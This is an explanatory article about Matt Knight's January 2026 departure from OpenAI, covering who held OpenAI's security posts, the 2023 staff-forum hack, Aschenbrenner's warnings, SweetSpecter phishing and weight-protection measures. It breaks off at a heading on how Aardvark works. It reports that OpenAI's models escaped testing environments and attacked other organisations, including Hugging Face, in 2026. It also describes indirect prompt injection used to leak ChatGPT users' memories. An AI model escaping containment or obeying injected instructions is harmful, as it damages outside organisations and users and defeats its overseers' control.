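# Matt Knight's departure from OpenAI in January 2026

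## What Matt Knight announced and what an AI company's security chief protects

Matt Knight is a security engineer who built the security programme at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and ran it for about five years. He joined in June 2020, when OpenAI was a small research lab, and announced on 26 January 2026 that he was leaving. By then he had moved from defending the company to building security tools for others, but most news reports of his exit called him OpenAI's chief information security officer, or CISO, the executive responsible for protecting a company's systems, data and staff from attack.

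Knight announced his departure on X by posting the note he had sent to colleagues. *OpenAI CISO Matt Knight steps down after over five years* (2026), from the Indian business outlet Storyboard18, is the fullest press account of the note, but it is mostly paraphrase. Knight recalled joining as the first security hire, when the lab was preparing to launch its language model GPT-3 and an experimental interface that let outside programmers use it. "Together, we built a security program that now protects a global platform," he wrote, adding that the platform had hundreds of millions of users. He counted defining security standards for a new kind of technology among the most meaningful parts of the job. His recent work had led to Aardvark, an AI agent that looks for flaws in software, and he thought its launch made this the right time to leave. He expected both the security organisation and Aardvark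 to keep growing under new leadership.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied publicly. According to Storyboard18, he thanked Knight, praised the quality of the security team and said Knight's work had been fundamental to the company's growth.

Knight gave timing as his reason for leaving. AI CERTs' *Security Leadership Shift*, a blog post from a company that sells professional certifications, quotes him as writing, "With Aardvark launched, this feels like the right moment to move on." Storyboard18's summary is consistent with this but doesn't include the sentence. AI CERTs concluded that turmoil had played no part in the resignation, but a farewell note can't establish that, because people rarely air a quarrel in a message to the whole company. Still, neither outlet reported a disagreement or described anything in the note that hinted at one.

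Knight had discussed his work the previous month in a16z's *The AI That Found A Bug In The World’s Most Audited Code*, a podcast episode from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. According to the transcript that StationLM (2025) published on 10 December, he said he could not be more excited by his current work and hoped to do "something really big" with Aardvark for the volunteers who maintain free software, though he and his team had not yet worked out what. Aardvark was still in private beta, open only to selected testers, so the launch that made January the right moment was an early milestone. His remarks are weak evidence that he planned to stay, because executives promote their products on podcasts whether or not they are about to resign, and less than seven weeks is enough time to change one's mind.

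Neither Storyboard18 nor AI CERTs reported Knight's next employer. He wrote only that he looked forward to exploring new ideas and opportunities, and there is no documented account of what he has done since. AI CERTs wrote that OpenAI had announced no successor, but this matters less than it sounds because Knight had already said on the podcast that he was no longer CISO.

### From radio research to OpenAI

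Knight came to security through radio. He took an engineering degree at Dartmouth College and worked as a consultant on hardware and wireless security. By 2016, according to the speaker biography in Chaos Computer Club's *Matt Knight*, he was at Bastille Networks, looking for vulnerabilities (software or hardware flaws that an attacker can use) in the wireless links of small connected devices. That year he documented how LoRa, a long-range, low-power radio system for such devices, works. Because LoRa's design was closed, he captured its signals and inferred from them how the system turned data into radio waves. On the podcast he credited free tools such as GNU Radio, software for processing radio signals on an ordinary computer, with making his career possible.

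By 2018, he was a security engineer at the self-driving car company Cruise Automation, according to another conference biography, BSidesSF's *Matt Knight*. He also co-founded Agitator, a small firm that worked on cybersecurity and radio research. The Mainstream's *OpenAI promotes Matthew Knight to the position of CISO* describes Agitator's business as dynamic management of the radio spectrum, which lets radios move between frequencies as they become free, instead of the usual practice of giving each user a fixed band.

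DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a three-year contest for radios that use AI to share the airwaves without a human planner. Agitator's team, "How Make Radio", was one of ten finalists from an initial field of more than 30 (DARPA, 2019). At the final in Los Angeles in October 2019, each round imitated a different problem, such as shrinking bandwidth or a sudden surge in traffic. A University of Florida team won the $2 million first prize, and Agitator did not make the top five that DARPA announced. DARPA listed teams but not their members, so the result is evidence about the company but little evidence of Knight's own part in it.

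Knight's background was in research. He had spent years taking closed systems apart, which is good training for thinking like an attacker. None of these biographies lists a job running security for a large organisation, though OpenAI was not a large organisation in 2020.

### Who was the first security hire?

Goldman (2026) gives the same description to another former OpenAI employee, Ari Herbert-Voss, in the title of a March 2026 Fortune article, *AI cybersecurity startup RunSybil, founded by OpenAI’s first security hire*. Herbert-Voss, who co-founded RunSybil, joined OpenAI in 2019, a year before Knight, so one of the two descriptions appears to be wrong.

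The conflict comes mostly from the headline. In the body of the article, Goldman calls Herbert-Voss OpenAI's first security *research* hire, and how he got the job explains the word "research". He was a doctoral student at Harvard when OpenAI released GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, and he thought it would change the economics of hacking. He sent demonstrations to Altman and to Jack Clark, then OpenAI's head of policy. Both were worried about the misuse of language models and asked him to come and study it. He researched what attackers might do to the world with OpenAI's technology.

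Knight's concern was what an attacker might do to OpenAI. AI CERTs describes him as the first dedicated security engineer, with the task of building a programme from nothing. In his case, "first security hire" probably means the same thing, the first person OpenAI hired to defend the company itself. Both descriptions can then be true, even though somebody must have looked after passwords and laptops before June 2020.

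The two jobs came to overlap. Knight's later teams also did research on AI and security, and OpenAI's security staff came to track hackers who used its models. Knight told the podcast about an early joint effort in which OpenAI and Microsoft identified users linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, studied what they were doing and removed them. He said those users were experimenting, mostly without much success.

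### What a security chief does

A CISO's work is largely administrative. The CISO decides who may access which systems, makes sure staff install updates, judges whether a supplier is safe to use, and runs the response when something goes wrong. Knight's job at OpenAI was broader than most CISOs'. According to a biography from the National Cryptologic Foundation, he led security, privacy and IT, along with research programmes and a grant scheme for outside work on cyber defence.

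Analysts spend much of their day on the tedious work of reading logs, the records that computers keep of what people do on them, and deciding what deserves a closer look. Knight said on the podcast that he arrived in 2020 hoping to automate much of this with GPT-3 but automated nothing, because the model either could not sort a few lines of log or made something up. Two years later, he said, his team got hold of a half-trained version of GPT-4 and gave it records of the commands that employees type into their own laptops and the company's servers. The model passed over someone setting up a web server but flagged commands that touched secrets or opened a "reverse shell", a connection that hands control of a machine to somebody elsewhere.

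The same team gave the model more than 60,000 leaked messages from a criminal hacking group, written in Russian slang, and asked whom the group was attacking and how. This kind of work, known as threat intelligence, would normally have needed linguists as well as technical staff. The team also had success with a simpler tool, a chatbot that asked employees routine questions during an investigation so that an expensive engineer didn't have to contact them one by one. Knight described the GPT-4 trials as playing around late at night, so they are more useful as examples of the job than as a measure of the model's ability.

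A company might watch its own employees' commands because an intruder who has stolen a password looks like an employee. Another reason is insider threat, the risk that someone with legitimate access steals, leaks or sabotages. *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026), a report on OpenAI's departures by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, recounts that Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees in July 2026, accusing them of stealing trade secrets. This is only an accusation, but it shows why insiders are hard to stop. Access controls don't stop people who are allowed in, and an employer that restricts access too much stops its own staff from working.

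A supply-chain attack reaches a company through software or services it takes from others, so it can succeed even if the CISO does everything right inside the company. Knight's example was XZ Utils, a free compression library that many Linux systems include and that a single volunteer maintained. Somebody using a false identity won the volunteer's trust, became a fellow maintainer and hid a back door in the code shortly before a major release. It had reached pre-release software for Linux systems by the time an engineer found it while investigating a small delay. If the engineer had ignored the delay, companies all over the world would have installed the back door in a routine update.

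### What is different at an AI company

Any large technology firm faces those risks, but an AI company also has assets that few others hold. The most valuable are the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Training may take months and an enormous amount of computing, but the result is a set of files. Anyone who copies the files can run the model, given enough chips, without the data or researchers needed to create it. They can also avoid the checks that OpenAI applies to customers on its own servers, and retrain the model to stop refusing requests. OpenAI cannot recall a stolen copy. It also cannot keep the weights offline, because the computers that answer customers' questions need them constantly.

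Research secrets are even harder to guard, because people can remember them and take them elsewhere. Knowing how a company prepares its data, or which experiments failed, may save a rival a year of work. Knight's account of GPT-4 shows how widely such knowledge spreads among the people who help develop a model. He recalled that the 2022 training run involved everybody, from researchers to the infrastructure and security teams, and that his own staff were trying out the model when it was about half finished.

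A competitor can sometimes get part of a model's value without breaking in. In distillation, one developer puts huge numbers of questions to another's model and trains its own on the answers. OpenAI's *Security*, an index of the company's security announcements, includes a post of 30 September 2026 about disrupting a coordinated distillation campaign. Because the copier uses the model as a customer, securing the weights does not help, and the defence depends on spotting suspicious patterns of use.

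An AI company's security chief also has to protect users' conversations. People tell chatbots about their health, their work and their marriages, and ChatGPT can store details between sessions as "memories". *Researchers Find ChatGPT Vulnerabilities That Let Attackers Trick AI Into Leaking Data* (The Hacker News, November 2025) reported seven weaknesses and attack techniques that the security firm Tenable had found in ChatGPT, which could expose users' memories and chat histories. They relied on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the chatbot will read, such as a web page, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. OpenAI had fixed some of the flaws by the time of the report. But the underlying weakness is the model's tendency to follow instructions, which also makes it useful, so an ordinary software patch may not solve the problem.

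Finally, the models can attack systems themselves. Most security planning assumes that the attacker is a person or a program directed by a person. To find out how dangerous its model is, a developer has to let the model try to break into systems, and the test is only as safe as the environment that contains it. In 2026 OpenAI's models escaped their testing environments and attacked other organisations, as reported in The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). A CISO at an AI company therefore has to contain the company's own models as well as keep intruders out.

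## Who held OpenAI's security posts from 2020 to 2026

When Knight left, OpenAI already had another CISO, Dane Stuckey, who had joined in October 2024. It is somewhat understandable that reporters missed this, because the two men's titles apparently overlapped for a while and news of each change came mostly in short posts on X.

### From head of security to CISO

Knight ran OpenAI's security for years before he had the title of CISO. According to The Mainstream, he had been head of security for almost four years by September 2024, which would mean he took the role in late 2020, a few months after he joined the company. OpenAI still called him Head of Security in May 2024.

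Altman made Knight CISO that September, along with other leadership changes, just after Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had left. Altman wrote that the promotion had been the plan for quite some time, though the timing could make it look like a hurried response to her departure. He also wrote that Knight had "already served in this capacity for a long time". Chief executives tend to say such things in a reshuffle, but it is easy to believe that Knight was already doing the job.

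### Stuckey's arrival

On 15 October 2024, a few weeks after Knight's promotion, Stuckey wrote on X that he had joined OpenAI from Palantir, a data analytics company with many government contracts. He had spent more than ten years in senior security posts there, over six of them as CISO. McKay's *Former Palantir CISO Dane Stuckey Joins OpenAI* lists digital forensics and incident response among Stuckey's skills, and notes that he banned Android devices at Palantir after the discovery of a hidden app on Google's Pixel phones.

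Knight had joined OpenAI without this kind of experience. McKay also linked the hire to OpenAI's reported interest in closer ties with the US Department of Defense, but this is a guess about motive. A company with hundreds of millions of users had other reasons to want a second experienced security executive.

The reports disagree about Knight's title from that day on. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Brings On Security Executive Dane Stuckey From Palantir* (2024) called Stuckey "co-chief information security officer" and reported that he would share the role with Knight. McKay also called him "co-CISO alongside Matt Knight". But SecurityWeek's *Dane Stuckey Joins OpenAI as CISO* called Stuckey the CISO, working alongside "Matt Knight, Head of Security at OpenAI". heise's *From Palantir to OpenAI* reported that Knight "will remain Head of Security" and that Stuckey would have the title of CISO.

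SecurityWeek was paraphrasing Stuckey, so its version is good evidence of how he described the arrangement. But if Knight had gone back to being only head of security, Altman would have taken the CISO title from him within weeks of calling it long planned. More likely, both men were CISO for a time and Knight also remained head of security. Fordham's *Fireside Chat*, a 2025 conference page, supports this reading by describing Knight's former job as "chief information security officer and head of security".

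How they divided the work is less clear. heise wrote that Stuckey would be responsible specifically for the security of AI models and systems, but one sentence in a news item is weak evidence.

### Knight's move to security products

By the time of the Fordham conference, Knight was no longer CISO. The conference page lists him as VP of security products and advertises a talk on how defending OpenAI had inspired "his new mission of bringing these defenses to the world". The page wrongly gives the moderator, Jason Healey, the same OpenAI job, apparently through a copying mistake. But the a16z podcast in December 2025 confirms that Knight had moved, by then as VP of security products and research.

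The exact date of the change is not public, but it came after October 2024 and before the conference. According to the summary on the podcast's episode page, Knight spent "five years as OpenAI's CISO" before he took over Aardvark. He had been at the company for more than four years before he got that title, so the figure is wrong for his time as CISO, but it works as a rough count of his time in charge of security. Five years from June 2020 is June 2025, which fits a "new mission" in 2025. The best estimate is the middle of 2025, give or take a few months.

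Stuckey then spoke for OpenAI on security. In October 2025 the company launched Atlas, a web browser with a built-in AI agent, and researchers soon showed that it was vulnerable to prompt injection. Fortune (2025) quoted Stuckey's response that such attacks were "a frontier, unsolved security problem", and gave his title as chief information security officer (CISO), without "co-". The Decoder called him head of security, which had been Knight's title. On 23 December, about five weeks before Knight's farewell note, Fortune again named Stuckey as CISO.

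### What "OpenAI CISO steps down" got wrong

The headline describes a job that Knight had already left. Storyboard18 introduced him as vice president and CISO, although the same article says he had led security products and research in recent years. Knight had founded OpenAI's security programme and was heading a young product when he left, but he was no longer in charge of the company's defences.

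OpenAI had no need to name a new CISO when Knight left, because Stuckey already held the post. AI CERTs nonetheless speculated about a successor. It was fair to ask who would take over Knight's product work on Aardvark, since he had not said.

The dates also affect how much of OpenAI's security record can be attributed to Knight. He was in charge when a hacker got into an internal staff forum in 2023. He had been out of the job for about a year when OpenAI's models attacked other organisations in 2026, though systems his team built may still have been in use. Anyone looking for a change in OpenAI's defences after the leadership changed should start in 2025, or even October 2024, rather than January 2026.

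### The posts after Knight left

It is uncertain whether Stuckey is still CISO. Fortune's December 2025 article is the latest dated reference to him in the post, and there is no known announcement of his departure. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reported in November that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, had recently taken charge of an initiative to secure OpenAI's internal systems. Sottiaux could lead that initiative without replacing Stuckey as CISO.

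On 2 November 2026 OpenAI announced that Dan Driscoll, a former US Secretary of the Army, would become Senior Counselor for National Security Modernization, a new position. He is to advise on how AI can strengthen national and cyber security, particularly among American allies. This is a different job from protecting OpenAI's own systems, so his hiring did not fill the CISO's post either.

Michael Aiello and Clint Gibler joined OpenAI in June 2026 to lead its cybersecurity products. Gibler explained his decision in tl;dr sec, the security newsletter he writes. He had long argued for "secure by design", which means building software so that whole classes of vulnerability cannot arise, instead of fixing flaws one at a time. He wrote that working at OpenAI made this feel tractable in a way it never had before. He hoped to "work for the security industry, at OpenAI", and promised that the newsletter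 would continue and still include good material from Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals.

Gibler's hopes resemble those of Knight, who had wanted Aardvark to help the volunteers behind free software. Gibler and Aiello are the closest Knight has to publicly known successors, but it isn't clear whether they inherited his exact post or his team. Someone evidently ran Aardvark between January and June, since OpenAI renamed it Codex Security in March, but it isn't clear who.

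| Date | Post and holder | Source |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Knight joins as the first dedicated security engineer | AI CERTs |
| About late 2020 | Knight is head of security | The Mainstream |
| September 2024 | Knight becomes CISO | The Mainstream |
| 15 October 2024 | Stuckey announces his arrival as CISO, or co-CISO with Knight | SecurityWeek; Bloomberg Law |
| Probably mid-2025 | Knight becomes VP of security products | Fordham |
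| 23 December 2025 | Latest dated reference to Stuckey as CISO | Fortune |
| 26 January 2026 | Knight announces that he is leaving | Storyboard18 |
| June 2026 | Aiello and Gibler join to lead cybersecurity products | tl;dr sec |

### The Safety and Security Committee

On 28 May 2024, soon after OpenAI began training its next frontier model, its board created a Safety and Security Committee. Bret Taylor chaired the committee and led it with three other directors, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman (OpenAI, 2024). Knight had a seat as head of security, along with four other staff members: the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the heads of preparedness, safety systems and alignment science.

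The committee was to make recommendations to the full board on critical safety and security decisions, and its first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's processes and safeguards. Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former director of the National Security Agency, joined it in June. In August OpenAI (2024) announced that Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, would join both the board and the committee.

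Several of these people were reviewing their own work. Knight was helping to assess security processes that he had largely built, and Altman was helping to advise the board on the company he ran. Including them was useful because a director who attends occasional meetings can't easily know which written safeguards staff follow. But with Altman as a member, the committee was badly placed to tell him to stop.

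The board changed the arrangement after the review. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), published on 16 September, the committee would become an independent oversight committee of the board, with Kolter as chair and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members. The new list left out Altman, Taylor and all five staff members, though Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*, led with Altman's removal.

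Knight therefore lost his seat in the same month that Altman made him CISO. Nobody on the new list was an OpenAI employee, so there is no reason to read this as a judgement on him. He had helped write the committee's advice and now ran one of the departments it oversaw. OpenAI said representatives of its safety and security teams would meet the committee regularly.

The review's security recommendations were rather general. OpenAI said it was pursuing more "internal information segmentation", or dividing up information so that employees can't see everything, and more staff for round-the-clock security operations. It said it would keep investing in the security of its research and product systems, and that it was considering an industry body through which AI companies could share intelligence about attacks. OpenAI set no deadlines or targets in the announcement, so it is hard for outsiders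 to judge whether it did what it promised.

The committee's strongest power, among those OpenAI has described, is to delay a model's release until the company has dealt with safety concerns. In its September 2024 announcement, OpenAI said the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board", which left some doubt about whether the committee could order a delay alone. In a February update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) attributed the authority to the committee without mentioning the full board. The committee also receives briefings on safety evaluations before major releases, and it must approve the framework that sets the criteria for a launch.

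The committee's authority over releases is of limited use against the threats a CISO deals with. A thief can copy a model's weights before its launch, and a model can break out of a test before the company decides whether to release it. The committee can press for better defences, but it depends on executives to report weaknesses and fix them. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. OpenAI (2026) said it was reviewing the incident with external advisers and under the committee's oversight.

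## The 2023 hack of a staff forum and the tighter controls that followed

The best-known security failure of Knight's years in charge happened in early 2023, when a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its AI from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest work. OpenAI kept the hack from the public until The New York Times reported it in July 2024, citing two anonymous people who knew about it. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024) is the fullest reprint of the article.

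The two sources said the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, so the model weights were probably safe. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) adds that the hacker apparently got no training data, algorithms, results or customer data. The claim about algorithms is doubtful, because researchers discussing a design can reveal how an algorithm works without posting any code. A photo caption in another reprint, The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), is more cautious and says only that the code stayed safe. The Times did not report what was in the stolen discussions or how the hacker got in, so the damage is hard to judge.

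Executives told employees about the hack at an all-hands meeting in San Francisco in April 2023 and also informed the board. They did not tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They thought the hacker was a private individual with no links to a foreign state, so they did not consider the hack a threat to national security. They did not tell the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

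Many companies keep quiet about breaches that don't affect customers, but OpenAI's decision not to call the FBI is harder to defend. It relied on the company's own belief that the hacker was a private individual, which the FBI was better placed to check, and a private individual can still sell secrets to a government. The Times attributed both decisions to unnamed executives, so it isn't clear what Knight advised.

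### Aschenbrenner's warnings

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems smarter than people. In a memo to board members, he argued that OpenAI was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. ITPro reported his view that a state could have hacked the messaging systems just as easily. That is hard to dispute for the forum, since an intelligence service has far more resources than a lone hacker. The hack is weaker evidence that a state could steal the model weights, which this hacker did not reach and may not have tried to.

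Aschenbrenner, though, was more worried about research secrets than about the weights of existing models. In Patel's *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a podcast interview from June 2024, he asked who would care if someone stole the weights of GPT-4. He estimated that better algorithms increase what the same amount of computing can achieve by about half an order of magnitude a year. That is tenfold in two years and a hundredfold in four, so a company with a few years' lead in methods could match a rival with a vastly larger computing cluster. If he was right, a forum where researchers explain what works is a very valuable target.

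He also told Patel that stealing such secrets was "extremely easy". His evidence came mostly from Google. He said Google DeepMind had placed itself at level zero on its security scale of zero to four, and he described a man who had allegedly taken AI code by pasting it into Apple's Notes app and exporting it as a PDF. He reasoned that a startup's security would be worse than Google's. This is plausible, and he had seen OpenAI from the inside, but he was vaguer about OpenAI's weaknesses. He mainly complained that managers called security their top priority but wouldn't pay for basic measures.

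Many accounts treat the hack and Aschenbrenner's memo as a single story. Morris (2024) wrote in *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* that the breach led Aschenbrenner to write to the board. But OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, told the Times that the company had dealt with the incident and informed the board before Aschenbrenner joined. Aschenbrenner told Patel that he first wrote the memo and showed it to a few colleagues and leaders, then sent it to board members only after a "major security incident" a few weeks later.

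Both accounts can be right if Aschenbrenner meant a different incident. He said that OpenAI fired him in spring 2024, just before his "cliff", the date when an employee first earns shares, usually a year after joining. He therefore probably joined in spring 2023 or later, after the hack. According to a correction to Patel's transcript, an item once linked there was also not the incident he had in mind. OpenAI may well have had another serious security incident under Knight that nobody has described publicly, though Aschenbrenner could also have misremembered the order of events.

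The Star's reprint leaves out Bourgeois's remark about the timing, which may help explain the confusion. In that remark, Bourgeois also confirmed the hack, which ITPro had described as unconfirmed.

### The dispute over his dismissal

The first reports of Aschenbrenner's dismissal attributed it to alleged leaks. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*, citing The Information, reported that OpenAI had fired him and his colleague Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking confidential information. Morris, also citing The Information, wrote that Aschenbrenner had allegedly leaked to journalists.

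Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document on safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments, after removing a reference to a future computing cluster. He said that when he asked what was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (a machine able to do anything the human brain can) by 2027 or 2028. He didn't think this was secret, because OpenAI had publicly given its superalignment work a four-year horizon.

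He said the human resources department had formally warned him for sending the memo to board members, and that someone there told him it was racist to worry about Chinese espionage. When OpenAI fired him months later, it allegedly told him that the memo was why "this is a firing and not a warning". Bourgeois said the company appreciated his concerns but that they "did not lead to his separation". She also said OpenAI disagreed with how he had described its security.

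Aschenbrenner accepted that OpenAI had accused him of leaking, and he and Bourgeois disagreed only about whether the memo made the punishment worse. In her published statement, Bourgeois did not deny the formal warning. Transformer reported his side in *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, but OpenAI did not answer its request for comment.

Aschenbrenner said he had turned down shares worth nearly $1 million rather than sign a restrictive agreement, which left him free to speak. He also stood to gain from the interview, which promoted his new investment firm and his essay series, Situational Awareness. The series argued that AI companies measured their security against "random tech startups", and Fortune (2025) later described it as the basis of his hedge fund's investment thesis. His account of the warning is probably accurate, but without the personnel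 records it is impossible to say how much the memo contributed to his firing.

Patel suggested OpenAI could argue that Aschenbrenner had gone outside the chain of command, though he rightly found it odd for a company to treat its own board as an outsider. Directors can't oversee security if employees risk a formal warning for telling them about it. Reports in 2026 described further staff warnings.

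The Times interviewed Knight for its July 2024 article, which pointed out that OpenAI cannot legally refuse to employ people because of their nationality, and that barring foreign talent could slow American AI research. "We need the best and brightest minds working on this technology," Knight said. "It comes with some risks, and we need to figure those out." He also said OpenAI had begun investing in security "years before ChatGPT", which fits his own hiring in 2020. In the published quotes, he does not mention the hack or address Aschenbrenner's argument that the investment was too small to stop a government.

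### SweetSpecter's emails to staff

By the time of that interview, a suspected China-based group had already tried to hack OpenAI. In May 2024, the group, which security researchers call SweetSpecter, sent employees phishing emails. According to OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024), the sender posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help and attached a file called "some problems.zip". Opening the shortcut inside would have displayed a document listing ChatGPT error messages and, in the background, installed SugarGh0st, a program that lets an attacker control a computer, take screenshots and copy data.

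OpenAI learned of the campaign from an outside security team. It then contacted the employees it believed SweetSpecter had targeted and found that existing controls had stopped the emails from reaching corporate accounts. But the group had also emailed personal accounts, which a company's email filters normally don't cover. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) describes the attempts on both kinds of account as unsuccessful but gives a specific finding only for corporate email.

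Proofpoint, an email security company, provided outside evidence that the attack happened, though it didn't check whether OpenAI's filters had worked. Its *Security Brief* describes the same attachment and dates its first sighting to 8 May 2024. Proofpoint found that the emails went to fewer than ten people, all apparently connected to one leading American AI organisation, which it did not name. It considered the malware unsophisticated but the targeting very precise, and thought the group probably wanted non-public information about generative AI. Earlier analysis had found signs of Chinese-speaking operators, but Proofpoint could not link the campaign to a specific state objective with high confidence. Fiegerman (2024) noted in *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees* that China's government has repeatedly denied American accusations of this kind.

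The tip also led OpenAI to ChatGPT accounts that used the same infrastructure as the attackers. People using those accounts had asked about software vulnerabilities, help with code and attachment names that filters wouldn't block. OpenAI banned the accounts and judged that the group could have found everything its models provided elsewhere.

OpenAI published all this in October 2024, five months after the attack. It was much more open about this attack than about the 2023 hack, which it had kept quiet, although it is easier for a company to disclose an attack that it says failed.

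### The 2024 plans for protecting model weights

OpenAI had set out its ideas for protecting model weights on 3 May 2024, a few days before Proofpoint first saw SweetSpecter's attachment. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) contrasts weights, which must be online to be useful, with a cryptocurrency wallet, which its owner can keep offline. OpenAI proposed six measures, most of which it said still needed research and investment.

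The most technical proposal was to extend encryption into the AI chips. The weights would stay encrypted until they were loaded onto a chip, and only approved chips could decrypt them. A hacker or foreign intelligence service that broke into the storage system would get files it couldn't use. OpenAI warned that the technology was young, and that similar protections on ordinary processors had contained vulnerabilities.

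OpenAI also wanted to isolate sensitive work from the internet and from the cloud provider's other customers. This would make it harder for outsiders to get in. It would also protect against insiders at the provider, for example if a foreign state bribed an engineer or stole an engineer's password. For data centres, OpenAI proposed guards, bans on carrying storage devices in or out, and rules requiring two people for sensitive tasks, which mainly protect against insiders. It also suggested "kill switches" that could cut off a data centre or wipe its data after a break-in.

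The other three proposals applied to any kind of attacker. Audits designed for AI would check whether cloud providers protected the weights against both outsiders and their own staff. AI tools would help defenders search records for signs of an attacker. Continued testing and overlapping controls would limit the damage when one defence failed.

A month later, on 5 June, OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) described controls the company said it already used. Knight was one of the paper's nine contributors. An employee who wanted access to stored research weights needed approval from more than one person, and access to sensitive resources expired after a set time. These controls make theft harder for a dishonest employee or an outsider who has taken over an employee's account. Changes to the code that ran the research infrastructure also needed several people's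 approval before going live, which makes it harder for one person to sabotage the system.

OpenAI's research computers could send data only to approved internet addresses, which would make it harder for a hacker or insider who reached the weights to send them out. OpenAI allowed exceptions when research required them, with compensating safeguards, and withheld the details of how it detected intruders. Both choices are reasonable, but they leave outsiders unable to judge how strict the system was in practice.

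The June post came out in the same week as Aschenbrenner's interview, but it was so detailed that OpenAI had probably started preparing it earlier. It answers part of his criticism by describing real obstacles to stealing the weights. But the hacker in 2023 took staff discussions rather than weights. OpenAI listed "algorithmic secrets" among the things its research systems had to protect, but approval rules for stored weights don't protect a secret that an employee has already posted in a forum.

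### The 2025 tightening

OpenAI's later restrictions dealt more directly with the problem in the forum. In July 2025 the Financial Times, citing several anonymous people close to the company, reported that OpenAI had overhauled its security. Under a practice called "tenting", employees could see or discuss a project only if they had clearance for it. Cryptopolitan's *OpenAI scales security to protect IP from Chinese foreign espionage threats* (2025), a summary of the newspaper's report, reports that staff were not to discuss the o1 model, known internally as "Strawberry", in open office areas unless they knew that the people around them also had clearance.

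Tenting limits what one insider can steal and, if the company applies the same rules to its messaging systems, what an outsider can read through one employee's account. The forum hack is a good argument for it, and OpenAI's board committee had in 2024 recommended dividing up internal information. Tenting also caused friction. One person quoted in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) said that at first "you either had everything or nothing", though access later became more selective.

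OpenAI also required fingerprint scans for certain rooms in its San Francisco office. The scans keep out strangers and employees without clearance, including anyone using a borrowed badge. They don't prevent spying by people who are allowed in, a problem raised by the October 2026 arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room. The company kept some of its technology on computers cut off from outside networks to protect it from remote hackers, including those working for states. It also vetted staff more strictly to guard against insider threats, especially from anyone a foreign government might recruit or plant.

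OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, which carries the opening of the newspaper's report, dates the start of the effort to 2024. The effort sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of copying its models through distillation, and DeepSeek did not comment. Fingerprint readers and offline computers can't stop distillation. OODA Loop mentions separate measures against it but doesn't describe them.

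OpenAI had tightened some controls before DeepSeek's release. It had developed o1 in 2024 and described its block on unapproved internet connections in June of that year, although SiliconANGLE listed a "hardened" version of the block among the new measures. A spokesperson quoted in City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* said the company was "investing heavily in our security and privacy programs", and OpenAI denied that any specific breach had prompted the changes. The DeepSeek episode probably sped up work already under way.

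The changes also spanned the handover from Knight to Stuckey, so neither man can be credited with all of them. Cryptopolitan was already calling Knight vice president of security products on 8 July 2025. It also reported concern that the focus on Chinese spying might cast unfair suspicion on employees of Asian descent, a risk that makes vetting for foreign recruitment hard to do well.

### What outsiders have checked

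| Measure | Threat it addresses | Evidence that it works or exists |
|---|---|---|
| Email filtering | Outside hackers, foreign states | Proofpoint documented the attack; only OpenAI reported that the filters stopped it |
| Several approvals for access to weights | Insiders, outsiders using staff accounts | OpenAI's description; an unnamed firm tested the research systems |
| Outgoing connections blocked unless approved | Outside hackers, foreign states, insiders | OpenAI's description and the same test; later press reports |
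| Need-to-know access to projects | Insiders, outsiders using staff accounts | Anonymous sources in the Financial Times |
| Fingerprint access to rooms | Intruders, staff without clearance | Anonymous sources in the Financial Times |
| Computers cut off from outside networks | Outside hackers, foreign states | Anonymous sources in the Financial Times |

OpenAI wrote in June 2024 that a "leading third-party security consultancy" had done a penetration test of its research systems, meaning that hired experts tried to break in. This test is the nearest thing to an outside check of how well OpenAI protected its weights, but OpenAI did not name the firm or publish the results, so readers can't tell what the testers were allowed to try or whether they succeeded.

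OpenAI also said in that post that it was still working out which compliance standard to apply to its research systems. RAND, an American research institute, has proposed five security levels for protecting model weights that could serve as a common scale. OpenAI did not claim to meet any of them in either 2024 post. If its controls worked as described, they would have made theft harder, but there is no public evidence that they could have stopped a determined state, which was Aschenbrenner's main concern.

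## Aardvark, the vulnerability-finding agent Knight launched before leaving

Aardvark is an AI agent that reads source code, looks for vulnerabilities and drafts fixes. OpenAI announced it on 30 October 2025. At the time, it ran on GPT-5 and only selected partners could try it. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* lists Knight as one of eight contributors. The company had been running the agent on its own code for several months before the announcement, so the security department Knight had built was one of its first users.

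### How Aardvark works

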